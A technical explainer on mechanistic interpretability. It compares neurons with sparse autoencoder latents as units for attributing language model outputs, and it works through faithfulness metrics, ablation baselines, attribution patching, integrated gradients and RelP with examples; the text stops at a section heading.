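# Attributing Language Model Outputs to Sparse Autoencoder Latents Instead of Neurons

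## Neurons, sparse autoencoders and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

Attribution methods score the internal units of a neural network by how much each contributed to an output. For a language model, these units can be the model's own neurons or the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the activity of one layer as a sum of a few learned directions. SAEs became popular for attribution because many neurons in language models seemed unreadable, firing on unrelated texts, while an SAE's directions often match a topic or grammatical property that a person can name. However, an SAE only approximates the layer, so an explanation built from latents can differ from what the model computes.

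In an example that recurs in this research, a language model scores "are" above "is" as the next word after "The parents", but "is" above "are" after "The parent". The aim is to identify which internal units caused the difference.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for these units in Pythia-70M, a small open model. When the units were SAE latents and terms for what the SAEs missed, fewer than 100 accounted for most of the model's performance on sentences of this kind. When the units were coordinates of the model's own activations, it took around 1,500 to account for half. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B, which is about a hundred times larger. They found that roughly 200 neurons inside the model's MLP blocks were enough for nearly all of the behaviour,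 with no SAE involved. With the scoring method held fixed, using the blocks' outputs as units instead gave circuits about a hundred times bigger. The number of units needed therefore depends on which kind of unit is counted.

### Where the units sit in a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each token. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on one token at a time. Both blocks read the stream and add their result back to it. Ignoring normalisation steps, the stream after layer $i$ is

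$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ is the attention output, $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ is the MLP output and $\mathbf{r}^{(0)}$ is the vector that stands for the token at the start. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" is the usual output measure for the example above.

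The MLP block first uses a matrix to map the stream to a longer vector, typically four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and another matrix, the down projection, brings the result back to the width of the stream. A neuron is one entry of the longer vector, read after the nonlinearity and before the down projection. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for the gated MLP blocks of current models. In these blocks, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, only one of which passes through the nonlinearity, so the activation can be large and negative as well as large and positive.

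Each column of the down projection belongs to one neuron and serves as its output vector, which stays the same for every input. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the activation only scales this vector before it enters the stream. The MLP output is the sum of these contributions.

The MLP output and the residual stream are also lists of numbers, and some papers call their entries neurons too. Marks and colleagues do, noting in a footnote that their "neurons" need not follow a nonlinearity. "Coordinates" is a safer word for these entries, because there is little reason to expect any one of them to mean anything. If we multiply a rotation into every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and its inverse into every matrix that reads from it, all the coordinates change but the model computes the same function. Elhage, Lasenby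 and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a 200-million-parameter model, after adjusting its normalisation step to ignore rotations, and the test loss barely changed.

Rotating neuron values before the nonlinearity and rotating them back afterward can change the result. Suppose two neurons have the values $(1, -1)$ and the nonlinearity is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without rotation, the result is $(1, 0)$. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$. The ReLU doesn't change this, so rotating back returns $(1, -1)$. The result therefore depends on the axes along which the ReLU is applied. Interpretability researchers call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes a concept somewhat more likely to line up with a single neuron, though nothing guarantees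 that it will.

In practice, some coordinates of the residual stream do stand out, with values up to 20 times larger than any other. In the 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 such outliers among 1,280 coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then trained models with a random rotation between the stream and the layers. These models performed just as well, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. They tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. An outlier coordinate is therefore weak evidence that it represents a concept.

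### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. A list of polysemantic neurons makes a poor explanation. If the neuron with the highest score for "are" fires on plural nouns, legal boilerplate and Korean text, a reader learns very little about the sentence at hand from seeing that neuron listed.

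The best-known proposed explanation for why training produces such neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out and tested on very small networks. It assumes that a feature, meaning a concept that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space. An $n$-dimensional space can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, so a network can use them to represent more features than it has dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature also registers as slight activity in others, which is called interference. If features are sparse, meaning rarely active, interference is rare too, and nonlinearities can filter much of it out.

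Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a simple example. Two independent features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are each present (value 1) with probability $p$ and otherwise absent (value 0). A one-dimensional layer stores them as $h = f_1 - f_2$, so a positive $h$ indicates the first feature and a negative $h$ the second. Reading the features this way fails only when both are present, because then $h = 0$ and both look absent. At $p = 0.01$, this method recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

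The toy networks trained by Elhage and colleagues learned arrangements of this sort on their own. Given five features and two dimensions, a network with dense features kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. These networks were tiny and trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones.

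Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features may have perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and the features do not interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap of feature directions, not by the behaviour of neurons. A neuron that responds to several features is also different from a feature that is spread over several neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) illustrates this with 100 imaginary neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Every neuron is polysemantic and there are twice as many features as neurons, but each feature is confined to one neuron. A reader who knew that the text was a novel could easily tell which feature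 each active neuron represented.

Researchers now dispute how well the superposition hypothesis describes large language models. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. The hypothesis still explains the design of SAEs, because if features are directions and outnumber the neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions.

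### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ from one place in the model, for example the residual stream at one layer or the MLP output. Its encoder computes an activation for each of a large number of latents, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the two steps are

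$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the biases $b_i$ and $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$ come out of training, as do the decoder directions. Training minimises the average of

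$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{v}_i\|$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second grows with the total activation of the latents, so it pushes most of them to zero. Increasing the constant $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. The penalty includes the length $\|\mathbf{v}_i\|$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match.

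ReLU is one of several activation rules. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest encoder values and sets the rest to zero, so the designer chooses the number of active latents directly and the loss needs no sparsity term. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. Its training penalty counts the active latents instead of summing their activations. If four latents have encoder values of 5, 2, 0.3 and −1, ReLU keeps the first three, TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the 5, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 keeps the 5 and the 2. The rule matters to attribution because a latent with an activation of zero adds nothing to the reconstruction but may switch on abruptly for a different input.

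Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on residual stream activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. One latent fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues call latents "features", as many papers do, but a latent is a product of the SAE's training and may not match a concept that the model uses.

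The reconstructions in that work explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which leaves a good deal out. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M missed between 1% and 15%. The missing part is the reconstruction error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, and with it the account becomes exact:

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

This identity holds for any SAE, however poor, because $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is defined as whatever the reconstruction leaves out. Marks and colleagues use it to treat the latents as if they were part of the model. They substitute the right-hand side for $\mathbf{x}$, which leaves the model's output exactly the same, and then score each latent. They also score the error as a single extra unit, called an error node, though people can't interpret it the way they can interpret a latent.

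### Switching units off

To find out whether a unit matters, researchers change it and run the model again. This is ablation, and it requires a baseline, the value that the unit takes instead of its own. If $m(x)$ is the output measure on input $x$, the effect of setting unit $u$ to its baseline $u_0$ is

$$m(x \mid u = u_0) - m(x)$$

Zero ablation sets the unit to zero. Mean ablation uses the unit's average over a set of texts. Counterfactual ablation, also known as resample ablation or activation patching, uses the unit's value on a contrasting input, such as "The parent" for "The parents".

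Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation remove different information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and counterfactual ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen texts and preserve what is constant. If every text is a subject waiting for its verb, these methods delete whether the subject is singular or plural but preserve the fact that a verb comes next. Zero ablation deletes both. It can also push a model into states that never occur in normal use, because zero need not be a typical value for a coordinate of the residual stream. Zero is less unusual for an SAE latent, because most latents are at zero most of the time.

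### Three meanings of "faithful"

Papers in this field call an explanation faithful when it reflects what the model does, but they measure at least three separate properties under that name.

One kind of faithfulness is substitution fidelity, which measures how much the model's behaviour changes when the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ replaces the activation $\mathbf{x}$. It tests the SAE as a whole rather than any particular explanation. It also differs from explained variance, because a reconstruction can miss a small part of the activation that later layers depend on, or a large part that they do not use. The test is trivial for neurons because there is no reconstruction to substitute.

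Estimate accuracy is how close a unit's attribution score comes to the effect that ablating the unit would show. Measuring every effect by ablation takes one run of the model per unit, and Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000 neurons at each token. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate all the effects together in a few runs. Marks and colleagues found that the estimates requiring the least computation were accurate for most latents and error nodes, but too low in the earliest layers.

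A circuit is the set of units, sometimes with the connections between them, that a researcher keeps as the explanation of a behaviour. To test its faithfulness, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the others. A circuit can keep nearly all of the behaviour even when its SAE reconstructs badly, provided the circuit includes the error nodes, which carry what the SAE misses. Accurate scores can also lead to a bad circuit. Suppose the output measure equals the larger of two units, both at 1, with a baseline of 0. Ablating either unit alone changes nothing, so the correct score for each is zero, but dropping both removes the whole behaviour.

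Good results on all three would still not show that an explanation is faithful in the sense many readers give the word. Shi and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" only for an account that predicts the results of interventions that were not used to build it. They distinguish this from functional substitution because a replacement can preserve the model's behaviour without reproducing the original computation.

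### Scoring a circuit

Let $m(M)$ be the average output measure of the full model, $m(C)$ the average with everything outside circuit $C$ ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ the average with every unit ablated. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both define

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Circuit completeness applies the same formula to the units outside the circuit, written $\bar{C}$, while the circuit itself is ablated:

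$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the logit of "are" exceeds that of "is" by 4 in the full model, by 1 with everything ablated, by 3.4 when only the circuit is left, and by 1.3 when only the rest is left. Faithfulness is then (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.8, and completeness is (1.3 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.1. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Lower completeness is better, despite the name, because it measures how much the circuit failed to capture. The two scores need not add up to 1, and faithfulness can exceed 1 if the ablated units were reducing the logit difference.

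The best-known circuit study in language models, on how GPT-2 picks the right name in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", reported the ratio $m(C)/m(M)$ without subtracting $m(\varnothing)$. In the example above, that ratio would be 3.4/4, or 85%, and a circuit with no units would score 25%.

The score also depends on the kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They differed in choices such as the baseline, the token positions and whether to ablate units or the connections between them, and scores for the same circuit were highly sensitive to these choices. This is partly because the baseline determines what the circuit has to do. When the baseline is the counterfactual "The parent", the circuit only has to supply the subject's number, but under zero ablation it also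 has to supply the rest of the grammar. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ablation, and two scores are comparable only if the ablations match.

Faithfulness scores also depend on which layers are exempt from the test. Marks and colleagues scored their circuits from layer 2 onward, since the earliest layers mostly handle particular words and the held-out sentences used different ones. To get a circuit small enough to label by hand for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", they raised the threshold until 86 units remained. The labelled diagram makes sense, with some units detecting the number of the subject and others promoting the matching verb form. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, meaning that those units restore about a fifth of the gap between the ablated model and the full one.

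"Completeness" has another meaning in the same literature. For attribution methods, it is the axiom that the scores of all units must add up to the total change in the output measure. Arora and colleagues use the word in both senses in a single paper. "Conservation" is a clearer name for the axiom. In the worked example, ablating everything lowers the measure from 4 to 1, so the scores must add up to 3. A method that gave every unit an equal share, including the useless ones, would still satisfy the axiom.

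## How attribution over latents is computed

Marks and colleagues replace an activation with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction plus the reconstruction error. This makes each latent a variable in the model's computation, so a gradient can measure how strongly the output depends on it.

### The procedure

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activation at one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 3 at the token "parents". Let $m$ be the output measure, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

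1. Run the model on the input and store $\mathbf{x}$ and $m$. If the baseline comes from a contrasting input, run the model on that input too.
2. Pass $\mathbf{x}$ through the SAE to get the latent activations $f_i$, the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
3. Splice the pieces back into the model by setting the activation to $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i \mathbf{v}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$.
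4. Run one backward pass from $m$. Training uses the same operation to find out how to adjust the weights, but here it collects derivatives with respect to activations. It returns the gradient $\mathbf{g} = \partial m / \partial \mathbf{x}$, which lists how fast $m$ changes with each coordinate of $\mathbf{x}$.
5. Multiply each unit's distance from its baseline by the gradient along its direction.

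With a superscript 0 for baseline values, the scores of latent $i$ and of the error node are

$$s_i = (f_i - f_i^0)\,(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{v}_i), \qquad s_\epsilon = \mathbf{g} \cdot (\boldsymbol{\epsilon} - \boldsymbol{\epsilon}^0)$$

The units whose scores exceed a chosen threshold in size make up the circuit.

For the splice in step 3, Marks and colleagues treat the error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as a constant when computing gradients. By default, software such as PyTorch would differentiate through this subtraction. Raising $f_i$ would then raise the reconstruction and lower the error by the same amount, so every latent's gradient would be zero. Treating the error as a constant would by itself distort the gradients in earlier layers, so Marks and colleagues also copy the gradient at the spliced vector directly to the original activation. For a single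 place in the model, it is simpler to leave the model unchanged, take $\mathbf{g}$ from an ordinary backward pass and apply the formulas above.

### Where the formula comes from

Treat $m$ as a function of the activation at this one place, with the rest of the input's computation held fixed. Setting latent $i$ to its baseline, while the other latents and the error stay as they are, moves the activation by $(f_i^0 - f_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the effect of any small move $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ by following the tangent at $\mathbf{x}$:

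$$m(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\Delta}) \approx m(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{g} \cdot \boldsymbol{\Delta}$$

Putting in the move for latent $i$ and rearranging gives

$$m(\mathbf{x}) - m\big(\mathbf{x} + (f_i^0 - f_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i\big) \approx (f_i - f_i^0)\,(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{v}_i) = s_i$$

The left side is the drop in the measure when the latent is set to its baseline. This is the ablation effect with its sign reversed, so a positive score means the latent supported the output. Marks and colleagues use the opposite sign, which doesn't change the ranking by magnitude.

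The factor $\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{v}_i$ comes from the chain rule. Raising $f_i$ by one unit adds $\mathbf{v}_i$ to the activation, so $\partial m / \partial f_i = \mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{v}_i$. The encoder affects the score only by setting $f_i$ and does not enter this derivative.

Researchers call this estimate attribution patching, or gradient times activation when the baseline is zero. Nanda introduced it in *Attribution Patching* for attention heads, neurons and other parts of the model, and the same derivation applies to latents. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that the compute needed for measured ablation grows linearly with the number of units. The gradient method needs two forward passes and one backward pass in total, or one of each with a zero baseline. Nanda estimates that it is about 30,000 times faster when applied to every attention head at every position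 of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

The tangent approximation can be inaccurate when the change is large or the function curves sharply. Nanda recommends using the method for exploration, then running real ablations on the top-scoring units. Missing a unit is then more harmful than flagging one wrongly, because the follow-up ablations catch only the false alarms.

The score also differs from the gradient alone. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) write in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that a gradient picks out latents that could cause an output if they were more active, while attribution picks out latents that were also active and so contributed to it. With a zero baseline, a latent that the encoder leaves at zero scores zero, however steep the gradient along its direction.

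### A worked example

Suppose that the activation has only two coordinates, $\mathbf{x} = (3, 2)$, and that the backward pass returns $\mathbf{g} = (2, -1)$. The SAE has three latents with decoder directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and no bias. On this input its encoder gives them activations of 1, 0 and 3. The reconstruction is

$$1 \cdot (1, 0) + 0 \cdot (0, 1) + 3 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8,\ 2.4)$$

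and the error is $(3, 2) - (2.8, 2.4) = (0.2, -0.4)$. With zero as the baseline for everything, the scores are as follows.

| Unit | Value | Gradient along its direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Coordinate 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Latent 1, direction (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Latent 2, direction (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Latent 3, direction (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error node | (0.2, −0.4) | | 0.8 |

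The attributions of the coordinates add up to 4, and so do those of the latents and the error node together. The coordinates give a large push towards "are" and a smaller push towards "is", while the latents give two moderate pushes towards "are" and the error node accounts for the remainder, which the SAE doesn't capture.

That remainder is larger than the quality of the reconstruction would suggest. The error has a squared length of 0.2, against 13 for the activation, so by the usual measure the SAE misses only 1.5%. Yet the error node carries 0.8 of the total effect of 4, or 20%. Part of the gap comes from squaring, since an error with 1.5% of the activation's squared length has about 12% of its length. The rest arises because the error happens to point more nearly along the gradient than the activation does. Training does not prevent this, because the loss penalises the size of the error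 and does not depend on the gradient. However, Marks and colleagues noticed that circuits built with better SAEs generally left a smaller share of the effect in the error nodes.

An error node's score can also obscure individual contributions, because it sums over all coordinates and opposite contributions cancel. If the error had been $(0.2, 0.4)$, its length would have been the same but its score would have been zero.

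### When the scores add up

The totals agree in the example because the units, taken together, make up the whole activation. If $\mathbf{x}^0$ is the activation with every latent and the error at baseline, then

$$\sum_i s_i + s_\epsilon = \mathbf{g} \cdot \Big(\sum_i (f_i - f_i^0)\,\mathbf{v}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon} - \boldsymbol{\epsilon}^0\Big) = \mathbf{g} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}^0)$$

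This sum is exact for any SAE, but only if it includes the error node. Without that node, the latents in the example account for 3.2, and the other 0.8 is missing from the sum.

Conservation also requires the scores to add up to the real change in the output measure, $m(\mathbf{x}) - m(\mathbf{x}^0)$, but the right-hand side above is only the tangent approximation of that change. The two agree if $m$ is linear between baseline and activation, which is rarely true of a whole language model. Attribution patching scores therefore add up exactly to the estimated change, which may differ from the real one.

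If the baseline sets every latent and the error to zero, the activation $\mathbf{x}^0$ equals the decoder bias $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$, so the scores divide up the effect of everything except the bias. If the baseline is a contrasting input, the bias is the same in both runs and cancels.

Scores from different layers cannot simply be added together either, as Nanda notes, because the sum can count the same effect twice. Suppose a latent in layer 3 activates a latent in layer 8, which raises the measure by 2. Ablating either latent would lower the measure by 2, so both should score 2, and their sum would be 4. Scores from a single layer can account for the whole output only if the units cover every route through the model at that depth. The residual stream covers every route, but the latents of one MLP output account only for what that MLP block added.

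### What the baseline does

The worked example explains why the measure is 4 rather than 0. Researchers often want to know why the model prefers "are" here but "is" after "The parent". To answer this narrower question, they take the baseline from the contrasting input, which can completely change the ranking.

Suppose latent 2 fires on singular nouns and pushes towards "is", which fits its negative gradient. Suppose also that its activation is 0 on "The parents" and 2 on "The parent", while the other latents and the error stay the same. Latents 1 and 3 now score zero because they don't differ between the two inputs. Latent 2 scores $(0 - 2) \times (-1) = 2$, which is the whole difference. So under this baseline, an inactive latent can rightly get credit for being off when it would have been on.

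A mean baseline compares a latent's activation on this input with its average activation. A latent with the same activation on every text scores zero, and one that is unusually active on this input scores in proportion to the excess. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over a large distribution of prompts, which removes whatever is common to text in general and needs no contrasting version of each prompt. A contrasting input is more precise, but writing one is much harder for a behaviour such as giving bad advice than for a simple contrast between singular and plural subjects.

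When there is a pair of inputs, researchers must also choose which run to modify. Marks and colleagues start with the run on the original input and replace its values with those from the contrasting one. Nanda restores original values in the contrasting run, and argues that this gives stronger evidence because a single unit that brings back the right answer must contain the key information. The two approaches give different results when units are redundant. In the earlier example, where the output equals the larger of two units, removing either unit has no effect, but restoring either brings back the whole effect. The same unit can also have different scores in the two directions because the gradient comes from the run being modified.

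### Averaging over tokens and prompts

A latent's score at a single token in one prompt is noisy and may reflect incidental wording. Averaging over many prompts helps, but only if each score measures the same thing.

Older attribution methods for images and text usually score the input itself, producing a saliency map that shows which pixels or words mattered. Maps for different inputs have no common units. For example, the second words of "The parents" and "After lunch" are unrelated, so an average score for "word 2" would be meaningless. Latent scores can be averaged across prompts because a latent has the same decoder direction wherever it occurs. If a latent for plural nouns scores 1.5 at the second token of one prompt and 1.7 at the seventh token of another, 1.6 is a sensible estimate of how much it supports plural verbs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing give this as a reason for attributing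 to latents instead of the raw input, and they average over both tokens and prompts. Neurons are also shared across prompts, so this is an advantage over saliency maps but not over neurons.

When all prompts follow one template, such as "The [noun] near the [noun]", Marks and colleagues average each latent's scores across prompts separately at each position, so the same latent at the subject and at the later noun counts as two units. For texts with no common structure, they sum a latent's scores over all tokens of each text and then average over texts.

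Scoring each token position separately matters because positive and negative scores can cancel when averaged. A latent for plural nouns may push the model toward the right verb when it fires on the subject and away from it when it fires on a distracting noun. If its scores at the two positions are 2 and −2, they average to zero, and the latent is left out of the circuit even though it has an important effect at both positions.

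### Integrated gradients

A single gradient gives a badly wrong score when the output has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $m(z) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $z = 2$ with a baseline of 0, the gradient is zero and so is the score, although $z$ is responsible for the output's entire rise from 0 to 1.

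Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual value. In the example the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the right answer, 1. For latents, the method becomes

$$s_i^{\mathrm{IG}} = (f_i - f_i^0) \int_0^1 \mathbf{g}(\alpha) \cdot \mathbf{v}_i \, d\alpha$$

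where $\mathbf{g}(\alpha)$ is the gradient at $\mathbf{x}^0 + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}^0)$. The error node has the same formula with $\boldsymbol{\epsilon} - \boldsymbol{\epsilon}^0$ in place of the latent's change. Adding everything up gives the integral of $\mathbf{g}(\alpha) \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}^0)$, which by the fundamental theorem of calculus is exactly $m(\mathbf{x}) - m(\mathbf{x}^0)$. Conservation therefore holds without any assumption that the model is linear, as long as all units move along the line together and the error node is one of them.

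Units can be moved from the baseline one at a time or all together, and the resulting scores can differ. Take $m = u_1 u_2$ with both units at 1 and a baseline of 0. If one unit moves while the other stays at 1, its integral is 1, which equals the effect of ablating it. But the two scores then add up to 2 when the total change is 1, and each unit needs its own set of runs. If both units move together, the gradient for each is $\alpha$, the fraction of the distance moved from the baseline. Its average is 0.5, so the scores add up to 1. Each score is then a share of the joint change and doesn't predict the effect of ablating that unit alone. Scoring thousands of latents in the same few passes requires moving them together.

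Researchers replace the integral with an average over $N$ points, each of which needs its own backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the true change. They recommend checking this sum and adding points if the error is too large. Marks and colleagues used 10 points. Their procedure also has to treat places in the model one at a time whenever one feeds into the next, so the number of backward passes grows with the depth of the model as well as with $N$. With 20 such places and 10 points each, it needs 200 backward passes, while attribution patching needs one. They accepted the extra computation because their models were small and because integrated gradients were much more accurate than attribution patching in the earliest layers.

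Arora and colleagues describe a version called conductance that avoids the dependence on depth. It moves the model's input along the line, and the internal units change as a result. At each step, it multiplies a unit's gradient by the change in that unit since the last step, so $N$ passes cover every layer. A popular shortcut averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the unit's total change, which is inaccurate if the unit changes unevenly. If the output is sensitive to a unit only in the first half of the line, and the unit changes only in the second half, conductance gives it zero and the shortcut gives it half its total change.

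Two attribution methods can both satisfy conservation and still divide the total differently. Take $m = \min(u_1, u_2)$ with $u_1 = 1$, $u_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $u_1$, the unit that sets the minimum. Shapley values, which average over every order in which the units could be switched on, give each unit half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective, but they also argue that a set of axioms uniquely justifies integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, though other sets of axioms do single out the method.

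### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, goes back to a single backward pass but changes what that pass computes. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the idea from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that pass the output backward through a network and divide it among the inputs of each layer. Arora and colleagues, who developed the same method concurrently, describe it as an ordinary gradient through a replacement model. This is a copy of the model in which certain numbers, computed on the current input, become constants. The copy gives the same output on that input, but it is linear, or close to it. The score of a latent is

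$$s_i^{\mathrm{RelP}} = (f_i - f_i^0)\,(\tilde{\mathbf{g}} \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{g}}$ is the gradient of $m$ in the copy. The only difference from attribution patching is $\tilde{\mathbf{g}}$ in place of $\mathbf{g}$, so the cost is the same.

| Operation | What it computes | Treatment in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm (normalisation) | $x_i$ divided by the root mean square of all coordinates | Freeze the divisor |
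| SiLU (the nonlinearity) | $x\,\sigma(x)$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function | Freeze $\sigma(x)$ |
| Attention | A weighted sum of values from earlier tokens | Freeze the weights |
| Gated MLP | The product of two numbers | Halve the gradient to each factor |

These rules exist to restore conservation. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions explains why ordinary gradients lack it: if scaling all inputs by $c$ scales the output by $c^k$, then

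$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k f(\mathbf{x})$$

For a linear map, $k = 1$, and gradient times activation sums to the output. For a product of two linear functions of the input, $k = 2$, so the total doubles each time a path passes through a gated MLP. RMSNorm has $k = 0$ (ignoring a tiny constant in the divisor) because rescaling its input doesn't change its output. Gradient times activation on the final residual stream therefore sums to zero, whatever the logits are. Jafari and colleagues call this relevance collapse.

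Freezing the divisor makes the normalisation linear, and halving the gradient reduces the product of input and gradient from $2f$ to $f$. SiLU has no fixed $k$, but freezing its sigmoid factor also makes this product equal the output. At $x = 2$, SiLU outputs 1.76, but multiplying its slope of 1.09 by the input gives 2.18. With $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ frozen, the slope is 0.88 and the product is 1.76.

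Arora and colleagues prove that the scores in each layer then add up to the output measure. The proof assumes a zero baseline and layers without bias terms. In models with biases, part of the total goes unassigned, because a bias adds to the output but isn't part of any unit's score. If the units are latents, the sum must also include the error node and the SAE's decoder bias.

However, the total that RelP conserves is the copy's, not the original model's. If we halved the final residual stream, the copy's logits would halve, but the original model's would stay the same because the normalisation would cancel the change. With a contrasting input as baseline, the scores sum to the change in the copy's output between the two inputs, and the copy is only guaranteed to match the original on one of them. How close the scores come to measured ablation effects therefore has to be tested. In tests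 by Jafari and colleagues, RelP's scores usually came closer than those of attribution patching.

Sundararajan and colleagues had objected years earlier that relevance propagation scores depend on how a network is written, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. Gradients, and hence integrated gradients, do not have this problem. The objection is less serious when the aim is to describe the internal steps of one particular model, because the way the function is written is then part of what needs explaining. But it does show that some of the rules are conventions, such as giving two factors in a product equal credit, which nothing in the model requires. Jafari and colleagues also mention that users must pick suitable rules for each architecture, which the gradient-based methods do not require.

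### Connecting latents across layers

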